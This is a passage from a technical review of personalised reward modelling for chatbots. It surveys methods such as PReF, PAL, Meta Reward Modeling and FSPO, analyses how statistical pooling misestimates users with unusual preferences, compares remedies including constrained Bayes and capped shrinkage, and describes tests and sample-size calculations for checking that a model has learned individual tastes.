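PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, has to estimate the shared functions and the users' weights at once. A poor starting point can ruin the result, so PReF works in two stages. It first arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and uses singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that best summarise the table. These patterns provide the starting values for the second stage, which adjusts the functions and weights to fit the choices,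 with a penalty on large user weights. For a new user, PReF keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights, with the same kind of penalty.

This penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, so it pulls the estimate of a new user's preferences towards indifference between all responses rather than towards the average taste. In the running example, if a user picks the detailed answer in two of five comparisons, the estimated weight on detail would be negative with PReF's penalty but positive with the population prior.

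The table must also contain several people's judgements of the same pair. PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so they didn't judge the same pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants and supply 50 judgements per prompt. The resulting functions may partly describe how people differ in a language model's simulations.

Barreto and colleagues learned their reward features from data that identify each rater. They also tried fitting personal weights to features from a model trained without distinguishing between raters, and the results were no better than without personalisation. Such a model learns to predict the average choice, so it can miss a feature if raters' opposite tastes for it cancel out. In the same comparison, their own method fitted 32 weights to ten answers per user. With more weights than answers, some combination of weights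 will normally fit every answer. The best-fitting weights are then infinite, as they are after ten identical choices in a row, unless the developer adds a prior.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places responses in a space where similar ones lie close together. In one version, each user has an ideal point in this space and prefers whichever response is closer to it. This version can represent a user who likes medium-length answers best, which a single weight on length cannot do. Each ideal point is a blend of K typical points, called prototypes, in proportions that add up to one. PAL fits the space, the prototypes and the training users' proportions together, then fits only the K proportions for a new user.

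Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the extra prediction error for a new user, in a simplified version of the model. If D numbers describe each response, N users supplied the training data and everybody gives n answers, the limit is roughly proportional to

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/n)

More training users reduce the left-hand term, but only more answers per user reduce √(K/n). PAL needs fewer answers per user because K replaces the much larger D in that term. But PAL cannot represent anybody outside the range of its prototypes. If the running example had prototypes with weights of −0.25 and 1.25, no blend of them could have a weight below −0.25. For a user with a weight of −1, who chooses detailed answers 27% of the time, PAL would predict at least 44%, even after thousands of answers from that user.

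### Learning how to adapt

Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *One Adapts to Any*, also describes users by weights on shared reward functions, but it chooses starting weights that are easy to adapt to each user. During training, it takes one gradient step from the starting weights to fit 10% of each user's data, then tests the adjusted weights on the other 90%. It uses the results to update both the starting weights and the reward functions, counting users more heavily if their choices remain hard to predict. For a new user, it begins with the same starting weights and takes one or a few gradient steps to fit that user's data.

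Keeping the adjustment short has much the same effect as pooling. In the running example, let the starting weight be the population mean of 0.5, which predicts that a user picks the detailed answer 62% of the time. A user who picks it in three of ten comparisons does so 3.2 times fewer than predicted. One step lowers the weight by the step size times this shortfall, so a step size of 0.23 gives a weight of about −0.25, close to the pooled estimate of −0.29. With 40 answers, the step size that matches pooling is only 0.08. A fixed step size therefore suits users who have given similar numbers of answers, whereas the pooling formula adjusts to each user's number.

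*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts a new user's earlier choices in a language model's prompt, and the model responds accordingly, without fitting any parameters for that user. Training consists of many exercises in which the model predicts a simulated user's choice from a few of that user's other choices. In a variant, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it along with the choices. The prior is implicit in what the model has learned about which tastes go together.

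Singh and colleagues point out that N choices between two options can distinguish up to 2^N types of user, or 1,024 for ten choices. Reaching this maximum requires perfectly reliable answers. By the earlier calculation, ten answers that are right 80% of the time can distinguish only about seven types, and ten that are right 62% of the time cannot reliably distinguish even two.

The simulated users could also make the model overconfident. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million choices by having language models judge responses on behalf of invented people. If a person's description was too vague to settle a choice, the researchers added details until it did. This gives the simulated users coherent tastes, which helps the model learn. But real users contradict themselves more often, so a model trained on simulated ones would tend to read too much into a single choice.

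### Which users the training data must include

Sharing reward functions helps only if the training data can determine them. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies what this requires of the users. Suppose there are two shared functions, detail and formality, and every training user weights them equally. If a model overstates a response's detail and understates its formality by the same amount, the errors cancel in every user's reward, so no amount of data from these users would reveal the mistake. Data from a single user who likes detail but dislikes formality would reveal it, because the errors would not cancel in that user's reward.

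If g lists the errors in the shared functions for some response and λ is a user's weights, the error in that user's reward is λ·g. The data can reveal g only if λ·g is nonzero for at least one user. If the users' weights span every direction, this is true for every nonzero g. Kang's condition is weaker and ignores errors that don't change any user's best response. Diverse users therefore help identify the shared functions, just as varied response pairs help identify the weights on detail and length.

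Kang considers a system that updates its estimates after every choice and favours responses that currently look best. Its regret is the reward that users lose when the response it ranks highest isn't their true favourite. If the diversity condition holds, the total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Kang proves that if the condition fails, the worst-case regret for a broad class of methods grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices. The system could still learn in that case, but it would never completely stop making mistakes.

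The second result may apply to fewer cases than it seems to. Both theorems assume that each user's best response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin, and that the set of possible models is closed and bounded. Under these assumptions, models that are almost impossible to tell apart should also agree on the best response, so the diversity condition apparently can't fail. Kang's guarantee for data collected in advance relies on the same assumptions and doesn't need the diversity condition.

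The condition is still useful advice for collecting data, especially with new users in mind, whom Kang's theorems don't cover. If no training user cares about formality, the shared functions need not represent it, and they won't help with a new user who does. The theorems also provide little information about learning from short records. Kang's main simulation used 400,000 choices from ten artificial users, or about 40,000 each.

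The number of training users matters too. Barreto and colleagues limit the gap between a fixed model's error on its training data and its error across all users. With m raters who each give n answers, the main part of this limit is proportional to

√((within-user variance / n + between-user variance) / m)

where both variances refer to the model's prediction errors. More answers per rater shrink only the within-user part, as extra cycles do in a series of n-of-1 trials. With a fixed number of raters, the limit therefore never reaches zero. For a fixed total number of answers, it is lowest when each answer comes from a newly drawn rater. But this concerns how well a given model's measured error carries over to other people. To learn that tastes differ in stable ways, the developer still needs at least two answers from some of the same people.

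### How many answers each of them must give

If each user gives too few answers, even data from infinitely many users may not be enough to learn what the users have in common. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves this for a model in which each user prefers the response closer to their own ideal point. All users share one measure of distance, or metric, which determines how much a difference in detail counts compared with a difference in formality.

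Their proof makes the problem easier by replacing each choice with an exact number, the difference between the squared distances from the ideal point to the two responses. If d numbers describe each response, the answer to a comparison of x with x′ is

(xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′) + (x − x′)ᵀv

The matrix M represents the shared metric, and v contains d numbers that depend on the metric and the user's ideal point. Subtracting any wrong metric's part from each of the user's answers leaves one linear equation per answer for the d unknown numbers in v. If there are at most d answers and the differences x − x′ are linearly independent, these equations always have a solution, so the wrong metric fits the user's answers perfectly, with a different ideal point. Each further user adds at most d equations but also d new unknowns, so the data never rule out any metric.

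So with two features, two answers per user give no information about the metric. With a third answer, each user contributes one equation for the metric, which has three unknown numbers, so at least three such users are needed. If the features were the 4,096 numbers that LoRe starts from, each user would have to give at least 4,097 answers before the data contained any information about the metric.

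This result depends on allowing the ideal points to lie anywhere. PAL's prototypes limit where they can lie, and a population prior makes some positions more probable than others. Under either assumption, a few answers per user can provide information about the metric, but what the developer learns is reliable only if the assumption is roughly right.

Wang and colleagues restrict the responses instead of the users. Suppose that responses on one topic differ in only three ways, while describing responses on all topics takes 100 numbers. Comparisons within the topic then involve only three unknown numbers per user, so a user's fourth answer provides information about the shared metric for that topic. The method learns a metric for each topic and combines them into one for the whole space. The full metric contains 5,050 unknown numbers and each topic supplies at most six, so learning the full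 metric would take at least 842 topics. A developer who only needs to compare responses on the same topic can skip combining the metrics.

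## Limiting how far pooling erases unusual users

Pooling lowers the average error, but it also makes users look more alike than they are. Estimates from each user's examples alone include random error, so their variance is the variance of the true weights divided by B. Pooling multiplies each estimate's distance from the mean by B, which multiplies the variance by B². The pooled estimates therefore have only B times the variance of the true weights.

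The distortion is greater when users have given fewer answers. In the running example, only about 15% of users have a negative pooled estimate after five answers each and 19% after ten, while the true share is 25%. Estimates from each user's answers alone overstate the share because random error spreads them out, with about 33% negative after five answers and 31% after ten.

### Who pays for the lower average error

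Consider a user whose weight is −0.5, lower than that of about 91% of users. Suppose the user's own estimate is normally distributed around the true weight with variance 4/n. After ten answers, this estimate has a 21% chance of being positive, which is the wrong sign. Pooling raises that chance to 41%, because the pooled estimate is negative only if the user's own estimate is below −0.36. For a user at the population mean, pooling reduces the chance of a wrong sign from 21% to 9%.

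| User's weight | Wrong direction, own answers only | Wrong direction, pooled | Squared error, own answers only | Squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 6% | 15% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| −0.50 | 21% | 41% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 21% | 9% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 2% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.23 |

*Ten answers per user, under the normal approximation.*

The approximation is rough here because ten comparisons can produce only eleven different counts. If the user at −0.5 picks the detailed answer four times out of ten, the pooled estimate is −0.03, just on the correct side of zero. Using the exact probabilities of the counts, we find that pooling raises this user's chance of a wrong direction from 22% to 31% and lowers the chance for the user at the mean from 22% to 13%. Both changes are in the same direction as under the approximation, but smaller.

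Under the normal approximation, pooling lowers the share of users whose preference is estimated in the wrong direction from 19% to 17%. The share falls from 16% to 7% among users who prefer detail, but rises from 27% to 46% among the minority who prefer concise answers. With pooling, nearly half of that minority would get the kind of answer they like less.

Pooling hurts fewer users by the measure of squared error. It raises a user's expected squared error only if the user's weight lies more than √(1 + 1/B) standard deviations from the mean. That applies to 6% of users after five answers and 10% after ten, and the share never exceeds 16%. For the user at −0.5, pooling reduces squared error from 0.40 to 0.31 but nearly doubles the chance of inferring the wrong direction.

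Pooling can make estimates much less accurate for users further from the average. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* simulates ten quantities, nine fairly close to zero and one that is four standard errors away. Pooling towards zero cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved all nine ordinary estimates, but it raised the error of the outlying one from 1.08 to 2.04.

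### When the prior is wrong

When the prior is correct, as assumed so far, pooling gives the lowest possible average error but makes estimates worse for unusual users. This loss shrinks as the user answers more questions, because B approaches 1. An incorrect prior can harm unusual users without minimizing average error, and in some cases the harm persists no matter how many questions they answer.

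Suppose 80% of users have a weight of 0.875 and prefer detailed answers, while the other 20% have a weight of −1 and prefer concise ones. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so a developer who fits a single bell curve gets the prior of the running example. For a user who picks the detailed answer in three of ten comparisons, that prior gives a pooled estimate of −0.29. The correct prior gives an 89% probability that this user belongs to the concise group, and an estimate of −0.79. The bell curve pulls the estimate towards the region between the groups because it places most users there, although none have weights in that region.

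Plotting the estimates may not reveal that the analyst assumed the wrong distribution. *Improving the Estimation of Site-Specific Effects and their Distribution in Multisite Trials* (Lee, Che and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that the estimates may resemble the assumed bell curve even if the true distribution has several peaks or long tails. More answers per user would eventually reveal the two groups.

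More answers don't help if the model doesn't allow negative weights. For the user whose weight is −0.5, the closest allowed weight is zero. The model then predicts that the user picks the detailed answer at least 50% of the time, although the true figure is 38%. It can also never recommend a concise answer.

A low-rank model can fail in the same way if the majority determines its shared reward functions. Suppose weights on detail vary as in the running example, while 5% of users have a weight of 1 on formality and the rest don't care about it. The average squared weight is 0.81 for detail and 0.05 for formality, so a model with only one shared function will learn one that rewards detail. When two answers are equally detailed, a user in the 5% picks the more formal one 73% of the time, but the model predicts 50%, no matter how many comparisons the user makes.

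Average accuracy is unlikely to reveal a gap like this if the minority is small. Adding a missing function that raises accuracy from 50% to 73% for one user in a hundred would raise the average by only 0.2 percentage points. Cai and colleagues found no noticeable gain from using more than two shared functions, but their average accuracy on PRISM varied by about 0.4 points between random splits of the data. Their result therefore doesn't rule out small groups whose tastes can't be represented with two functions.

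Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested the extreme case of one reward model for everybody. They simulated 60 raters, with 20 each preferring concise, detailed and technical answers. The shared model agreed with 56% of choices in one group and about 40% in each of the other two. Separate models for clusters of raters with similar preferences reached 64% to 73%. This is weak evidence that a majority's preferences override a minority's, since the three groups were the same size. The shared model's overall accuracy was also only 47%, worse than guessing, so it had learned little that was useful for any group.

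### Capping the distance an estimate can move

One way to reduce the harm from pooling is to limit how far it can move any estimate. Efron and Morris (1975) call this limited translation in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. The analyst calculates the pooled estimate as usual, but if it lies more than D standard errors from the person's own estimate, the analyst moves the person's estimate only D standard errors toward it. Efron and Morris had earlier proposed such compromises for a single quantity with a normal prior, because the usual pooled estimate does badly when the true value is far from the prior's mean.

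Their example uses the batting averages (the share of attempts that produced a hit) of 18 baseball players. They predicted each player's average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 attempts. Pooling reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, but it treated Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, as an ordinary player who had been lucky. Clemente hit 0.400 in his first 45 attempts, and pooling predicted 0.290 for the rest of the season, when he hit 0.346.

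With 18 players, pooling could raise one player's expected error to 4.60 times the error from using his own average alone. This worst-case ratio is about a quarter of the number of people, so an isolated outlier can have a larger expected error in a larger group. Limiting how far pooling could move each estimate from the player's own average to about 0.7 standard errors reduced the worst-case ratio to 1.52 and kept 80% of the expected savings from pooling. With this limit, the prediction for Clemente became 0.351.

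The cap did not help everybody with an extreme record. Thurman Munson began the season at 0.178 and then hit 0.316. Pooling predicted 0.244, and the cap lowered this to 0.218. Limited translation keeps the estimate close to a person's own data when those data look unusual, even if the person was only unlucky. In this season, the cap of 0.7 standard errors raised total error by about 16% compared with full pooling, while a looser cap lowered it slightly.

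Without a cap, pooling can increase an unusual user's error without limit. A cap of D standard errors keeps every user's expected squared error to at most 1 + D² times the error from using their own answers alone, or twice that error when D is 1. In the running example, a cap of one standard error gives up only 4% of pooling's average gain after ten answers.

But this cap doesn't make the estimate for the user at −0.5 any less likely to have the wrong sign. Pooling turns an estimate positive when the user's own data put it between −0.36 and 0. That takes a move of less than 0.4, and the cap allows moves of up to 0.63. Reducing the chance of a wrong sign from 41% to 29% would require a cap of a quarter of a standard error, which would give up about half of the average gain.

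### Restoring the spread of the estimates

A developer can also spread out the pooled estimates until they vary as much as users do. Statisticians call these constrained Bayes estimates. Thomas Louis introduced them in 1984 for normal distributions, and *Constrained Bayes Estimation With Applications* (1992) developed them further. One motive for the later paper was to identify people or groups above or below a cutoff, as a developer must do to separate users who want detail from those who don't.

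In the running example, the constrained estimate multiplies each user's distance from the mean by √B instead of B. After ten answers, it keeps 76% of the distance rather than 58%. By design, 25% of the estimates are negative, which matches the share of users who prefer concise answers. For the user at −0.5, the chance of estimating the wrong direction falls to 29%, the same as with the tight cap. The mean squared error is 0.26, between 0.23 for full pooling and 0.32 for the cap.

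Although the constrained estimates are negative for the right number of users, about 35% of those users actually prefer detail. If every user has given the same number of answers, stretching the estimates leaves the order of users unchanged and only moves the point at which the chatbot switches to concise answers, so it adds no information about who prefers concise answers.

Sometimes the order matters too, for instance when a developer wants to interview the users who most dislike long answers. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, point out that no set of estimates can be best for individual values, ranks and the overall histogram at the same time. Their compromise has three steps:

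1. Estimate the distribution of weights by averaging all users' posterior distributions.
2. Rank the users by their expected rank, which takes into account how uncertain each estimate is.
3. Divide the estimated distribution into evenly spaced percentiles and assign these values to users in order of rank.

When users' weights are normally distributed and every user has given the same number of answers, this method produces nearly the same results as constrained estimates. The results differ when some users have given two answers and others fifty, or when the distribution of weights is lopsided.

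Lee, Che and colleagues compared the methods on simulated education trials with 25 to 300 sites, such as schools, whose treatment effects varied. Ordinary pooled estimates always had the lowest average error for individual sites, but constrained and triple-goal estimates usually described the distribution of effects across sites better. The accuracy of the rankings depended mainly on how precise the data were and hardly at all on the method.

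When the reward function has several features, matching the variance of each weight separately may not be enough, because users' tastes for different features can be correlated. *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (2025) extends constrained estimates to several dimensions and shows how to match the whole distribution instead of just its variance. The choice of what to match depends on how the developer will use the estimates, and the paper gives no general rule for making it.

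### Priors that allow for unusual users

Instead of adjusting the estimates afterwards, a developer can choose a heavy-tailed prior, which gives extreme weights more probability than a normal prior does. One option is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled here to the same mean and standard deviation as the running example. If a user's own estimate after ten answers is −2.5, the normal prior moves it to −1.25 and the heavy-tailed prior only to about −1.9.

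A heavy-tailed prior helps very unusual users but hurts moderately unusual ones. To keep a standard deviation of 0.75 despite its long tails, it must place most users closer to the mean than a normal prior does. If the user's own estimate is −0.5, the normal prior moves it to −0.08 and the heavy-tailed prior moves it to about +0.09. The table compares the remedies on a normally distributed population.

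| Estimate after ten answers | Mean squared error | Share of negative estimates (25% is correct) | Wrong direction, user at −0.5 | Wrong direction, user at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers only | 0.40 | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Pooled | 0.23 | 19% | 41% | 9% |
| Pooled, capped at one standard error | 0.24 | 19% | 41% | 9% |
| Constrained | 0.26 | 25% | 29% | 15% |
| Heavy-tailed prior | 0.25 | 12% | 60% | 3% |

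When users fall into camps, a mixture of several bell curves is a better choice, and the two-camp example shows how much it can gain. But the developer must estimate the mixture from noisy answers. In the simulations by Lee, Che and colleagues, the true distribution was often a mixture of two bell curves, which a flexible prior could in principle fit. With 300 sites, the flexible prior described the distribution clearly better than a single bell curve once B exceeded about 0.2. With 75 or 100 sites, B had to exceed about 0.4, and with 25 sites the flexible prior never did significantly better. In the running example, B passes 0.2 after two answers per user and 0.4 after five. A chatbot with thousands of users should therefore have enough data for a flexible prior, even if each user gives only a few answers.

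### Giving hard-to-predict users more weight in training

Cai and colleagues aim to protect unusual users by giving more weight in training to users who are hard to predict. Users whose prediction error is above a threshold count more in the next update, and the others still count, but less.

The benefit was small. On PRISM, accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% of new users was 37.9% with the extra weighting and 37.2% without it, and average accuracy was 64.9% with it and 64.5% without. Each figure varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points between random splits, so the differences could be partly due to chance. When Cai and colleagues concentrated the weighting on the hardest 10% of users instead of the hardest half, average accuracy fell and the hardest users did not benefit.

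The accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of users is also a poor measure of how the model treats unusual people. Suppose the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, and each user had 11 test pairs. The lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 40% by chance. Low scores in that group may therefore be due more to chance than to unusual preferences.

Another drawback of using prediction error to decide who needs help is that it is high for inconsistent users as well as unusual ones. Even a perfect model has an average log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, of 0.69 for a user who chooses at random and 0.58 for a user with a weight of −1. Once the model fits both users well, the weighting therefore favours the random user, who has no preference to learn.

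### Knowing the population but not the person

Constrained estimates and flexible priors both need a good estimate of how tastes vary across users. A developer can get one without knowing where any particular user falls. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates this with many coins of unknown bias, each tossed twice. About a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and the rest land once each way. If the coins differed much in bias, more of them would have landed the same way twice. Nearly all the coins must therefore be fair, including most of those that landed heads twice.

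In preference learning, each user can be treated as a coin whose bias p is the chance that the user chooses the detailed answer. With t answers from each user, the developer can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. Aiyer and Shao use these estimates to correct the average reward. Tian and colleagues instead search for the distribution of p whose averages match the estimates most closely.

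The error here is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance users' values of p would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. A histogram of each user's own rate of choosing the detailed answer has an error of order 1/√t, no matter how many users there are. With enough users, matching the averages reduces the error to order 1/t, so quadrupling the number of answers per user cuts it to a quarter instead of a half.

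No method can do better than order 1/t in the worst case. Even with unlimited users, some distribution leaves an expected error above 1/(4t), because t answers per user contain no information about averages of higher powers than pᵗ. Two populations show what that means:

| Population | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moderate camps | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
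| Mostly indifferent, a few absolutely firm | 12.5% | 0 | 75% | 0 | 12.5% |

The averages of p, p² and p³ are the same in both populations. So if each user gives three answers, 21.9% choose the detailed answer every time in both populations, and the shares choosing it twice, once or never also match. With a fourth answer, 16.0% of users in the first population and 17.2% in the second would choose the detailed answer all four times, but telling those percentages apart requires thousands of users.

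The moment-matching guarantee requires a number of users that grows exponentially with t, because the averages of high powers are hard to estimate. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, avoid part of this problem by choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. With N users, their method also has an error of order 1/t when t is at most about log N. For longer records, up to a limit that grows with N, the error is of order 1/√(t log N). They prove that no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. With a million users, √(log N) is about 3.7, so the advantage over a histogram of users' own rates is limited.

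These rates describe how errors shrink but are little guide to accuracy after ten answers. The guarantee of Tian and colleagues contains the term π/t, which is 0.31 when t is 10. If every user chose at random, a histogram of users' own rates would have an error of only about 0.12. The guarantee must hold for the least favourable population, so the methods may be much more accurate on real ones.

Data from more users improves the estimate of the population, but it can't replace answers from the individual. In the running example, suppose the developer knows the distribution of weights exactly. The standard deviation of a user's weight is 0.75 before the user answers anything and still 0.48 after ten answers. Data from another million people would not reduce it further. The population's shape can also change how the developer should interpret the same answers. If a user has chosen the detailed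 answer three times out of three, there is a 96% probability that the user belongs to the camp that prefers detail in the first population above. In the second population, there is a 43% probability that the user has no preference at all.

### When squared error is the wrong measure

A defender of pooling can reply that, with a correct prior, the pooled estimate has the lowest expected squared error given the user's answers, so any remedy in the table raises the average error. If the chatbot must choose between a detailed and a concise answer, following the sign of the pooled estimate also gives users the highest average reward. A developer cannot recognise the user at −0.5 from ten answers alone and make an exception, because many users with the same record prefer detail.

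The reply assumes that a gain for one user makes up for an equal loss to another. That is reasonable when the stakes are low and each user is in the minority on some questions and the majority on others. It is less convincing when the same people lose on every feature, or when a developer has promised each group a minimum quality of service, since an average cannot show whether each group receives it.

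Squared error is also the wrong measure for describing users as a group. Frey and Cressie (2003), in *Some results on constrained Bayes estimators*, note that pooled estimates usually give biased answers about nonlinear summaries of a group, such as the share of its members below a cutoff. A product team that used pooled estimates to count users with a given preference might drop concise answers because they seemed less popular than they are.

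Finally, mistakes in opposite directions may do unequal harm. Suppose giving a detailed answer to somebody who prefers concise ones is three times as harmful as the reverse, perhaps because some of these users have difficulty reading long texts. The developer should then give a concise answer whenever the probability that the user prefers one exceeds 25%, which after ten answers means whenever the pooled estimate is below 0.33. The user at −0.5 would get the wrong kind of answer 13% of the time instead of 41%, but the user at the mean would get it 32% of the time instead of 9%. This rule changes only the point at which the chatbot switches, and leaves the prior and the pooled estimate the same.

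## Testing whether a fitted model has learned the individual

Choosing between pooled and constrained estimates matters only if the fitted weights contain information about the user. A model may predict one user's new choices well because it predicts everybody's well, so high accuracy doesn't show that the weights contain such information. A developer can use five tests, in this order, to separate learning about the individual from other reasons for high accuracy.

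| Test | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole prompts | The model has memorised particular responses |
| Compare with the population-only model | The gain comes from a better average |
| Swap in another user's weights | The weights don't describe this user |
| Plant a known taste in the data | The method would miss a real taste of that strength |
| Compare with the noise ceiling | Below it, there is room to improve; above it, the test data have leaked |

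### Prompts the model has not seen

A developer who withholds a prompt for testing should also withhold every response to it. Suppose a user has rated four responses to one prompt. If some of the six resulting pairs go into the training data and the rest into the test, the same responses can appear in both. A model that has learned that the user preferred A to B and B to C can predict A over C without learning any preference that carries over to another prompt. Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole conversation turns when they tested LoRe on Community Alignment. LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones.

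Splitting by prompt doesn't catch an error that affects the training and test data alike. Eldagla and colleagues found one in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation, and held-out accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model that supplies LoRe's features. LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the error had affected their published accuracies.

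Comparing the model's 98% score with the noise ceiling could have revealed the problem. The small retest described earlier suggested a ceiling between 68% and 80%. The ceiling will differ for other questions, but 98% is implausibly high for human choices between chatbot responses. Comparing the model with a population-only model, or with one that used another user's weights, would also have exposed the leak. Both would have scored about 98% too, because the brackets marked the losing response for every user.

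### The average user and the wrong user

The developer builds the population-only model by setting every user's personal deviation to zero and leaving the rest of the fitted model unchanged. An off-the-shelf reward model is a poor substitute because training on the new data can improve the average prediction without capturing anything about individuals. For the swap test, the developer predicts each user's choices with weights fitted to another user.

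The running example shows why both comparisons are useful.

| How the system predicts a user's next choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always the detailed answer | 60.9% |
| Majority of the user's own three choices | 60.1% |
| Majority of another user's three choices | 53.2% |
| Pooled estimate from the user's own ten choices | 63.7% |
| Pooled estimate from another user's ten choices | 55.7% |
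| The user's true weight | 66.3% |

A user's own three choices predict the next one 7 points better than another user's three choices, so they contain information about that user. They do slightly worse than always predicting the detailed answer, because the system follows them without pooling. A developer who saw only the comparison with this population baseline might conclude that users don't differ, when the right response is to pool more. If the user's own choices had predicted only as well as another user's, pooling could not have helped.

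Conversely, a personal model may beat the population-only model but do just as well when given a stranger's data. This can happen, for instance, because any user's examples in a language model's prompt help clarify the task. The gain is then real but does not come from information about the individual.

After ten answers, the pooled estimate scores 63.7%, a gain of 2.7 points over the population rule. Knowing every user's true weight would gain 5.4 points, so the pooled estimate achieves about half of the possible gain, even though 63.7% looks poor on its own.

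Developers should compare models' predictions rather than their weights, because models with different weights can make similar predictions. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the population's direction separately to two halves of 941 Community Alignment users. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical. Yet their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and their accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other.

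### A better average on two real datasets

Eldagla and colleagues ran most of these tests on their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, which penalises a person's weights for deviating far from the population's. They used 200 people from Community Alignment with a median of 225 comparisons, far more than ordinary users provide. They also used all 1,029 participants in the PRISM training split, with 15,754 held-out pairs.

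On Community Alignment, the method predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 points more than the general-purpose reward model that supplied its features. The whole gain came from a better model of average preferences rather than from personalisation, since the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. The penalty does not explain this result, because the deviations produced no gain even when it was removed. They also produced no gain among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

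The researchers then fitted the model to 140 of the 200 people and adapted it to the other 60, changing only the personal deviation.

| Comparisons from each new user | Change in accuracy from adapting, in points |
|---|---|
| 5 | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

*The ± figures show the variation between three runs.*

Adapting never helped. Too little pooling would produce the larger losses after five and ten comparisons, as with the majority of three choices in the running example, but the runs vary too much to be sure. The population's direction alone beat the general-purpose model by 2.9 points on these new users, almost the same margin as on the training users.

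The swap test supported the same conclusion. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's direction did.

Predicting that participants would choose the answer with more words was right for only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment. This pooled figure could mean either that participants cared little about length or that they had opposite preferences that cancelled out.

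### Planting a taste to see whether the method finds it

The null result could mean that participants hardly differed or that the method couldn't find their differences. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues built 60 artificial users with different, known likes and dislikes among ten concepts and had them all judge responses from the same pool. In one run, the population's direction predicted 52% of held-out choices and a user's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a user's own direction was on average 40 points more accurate than another user's, compared with about zero for real people.

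Artificial users and responses may be easier to learn from than real ones, so the researchers also added an artificial preference to PRISM. They took the numerical difference between the two responses in each real pair, removed any existing preference along one chosen direction, and added a signal of known size. The signal pointed one way for half of the users and the opposite way for the rest. With about 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the signal to 83% with it. A user's own direction then predicted 88% of choices, while a single direction for everyone predicted 57%. PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal a preference of this kind.

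However, the planted taste was very strong. The weaker of the two signals tested was half as long as a typical difference between two responses. These differences are lists of 4,096 numbers, and if they were spread evenly over all directions, the typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of the length. The signal would then be 32 times the typical variation along its direction. It also pointed the same way in every pair from a given user, whereas users in the running example often contradict themselves. Planting a series of weaker and less consistent signals would show how weak a taste the method can detect.

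Other aspects of the study limit what can be concluded from the null result. All the features came from one reward model, Skywork-Reward, and the method could represent only tastes that are weighted sums of those features. Skywork-Reward learned from pooled choices, so its features may omit properties that some people like and others dislike. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted direction rather than someone else's. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that both datasets may still contain individual preferences that are weaker or take another form.

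### How many users a test needs

A null result means little if the test was too small to detect a plausible gain. Two percentage points is a reasonable gain to test for, since personal estimates in the running example beat the population rule by 1.7 points after five answers and 2.7 after ten.

Both models should predict the same held-out pairs. Score a pair +1 if only the personal model is right, −1 if only the population-only model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain in accuracy. With U users and m held-out pairs from each, its variance has the same form as in a series of n-of-1 trials:

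variance of the measured gain = (between-user variance + within-user variance / m) / U

In the running example, after ten answers per user, the between-user variance is about 0.018 and the within-user variance about 0.22. To detect a gain of 0.02 with 80% probability at the 5% level, the standard error must be 0.02/2.80, or 0.0071. The required number of users is therefore

U = 19,600 × (0.018 + 0.22/m)

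| Held-out pairs per user | Users needed | Total held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 6,100 |
| 15 | 640 | 9,600 |
| 45 | 450 | 20,000 |
| Unlimited | 350 | Unlimited |

Extra pairs can't make up for too few users, because some users gain from a personal model while others lose, and a small sample may contain too many of either group. Treating 9,000 pairs from 200 people as 9,000 independent observations would make the result look much more certain than it is.

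With the same variances, a test on PRISM's 1,029 users, with roughly 15 pairs each, can reliably detect a gain of about 1.6 points. With the 200 people from Community Alignment and 45 pairs each, the gain must be about 3 points, and the test would detect a two-point gain less than half the time. With the 60 new users, the gain must exceed 5 points.

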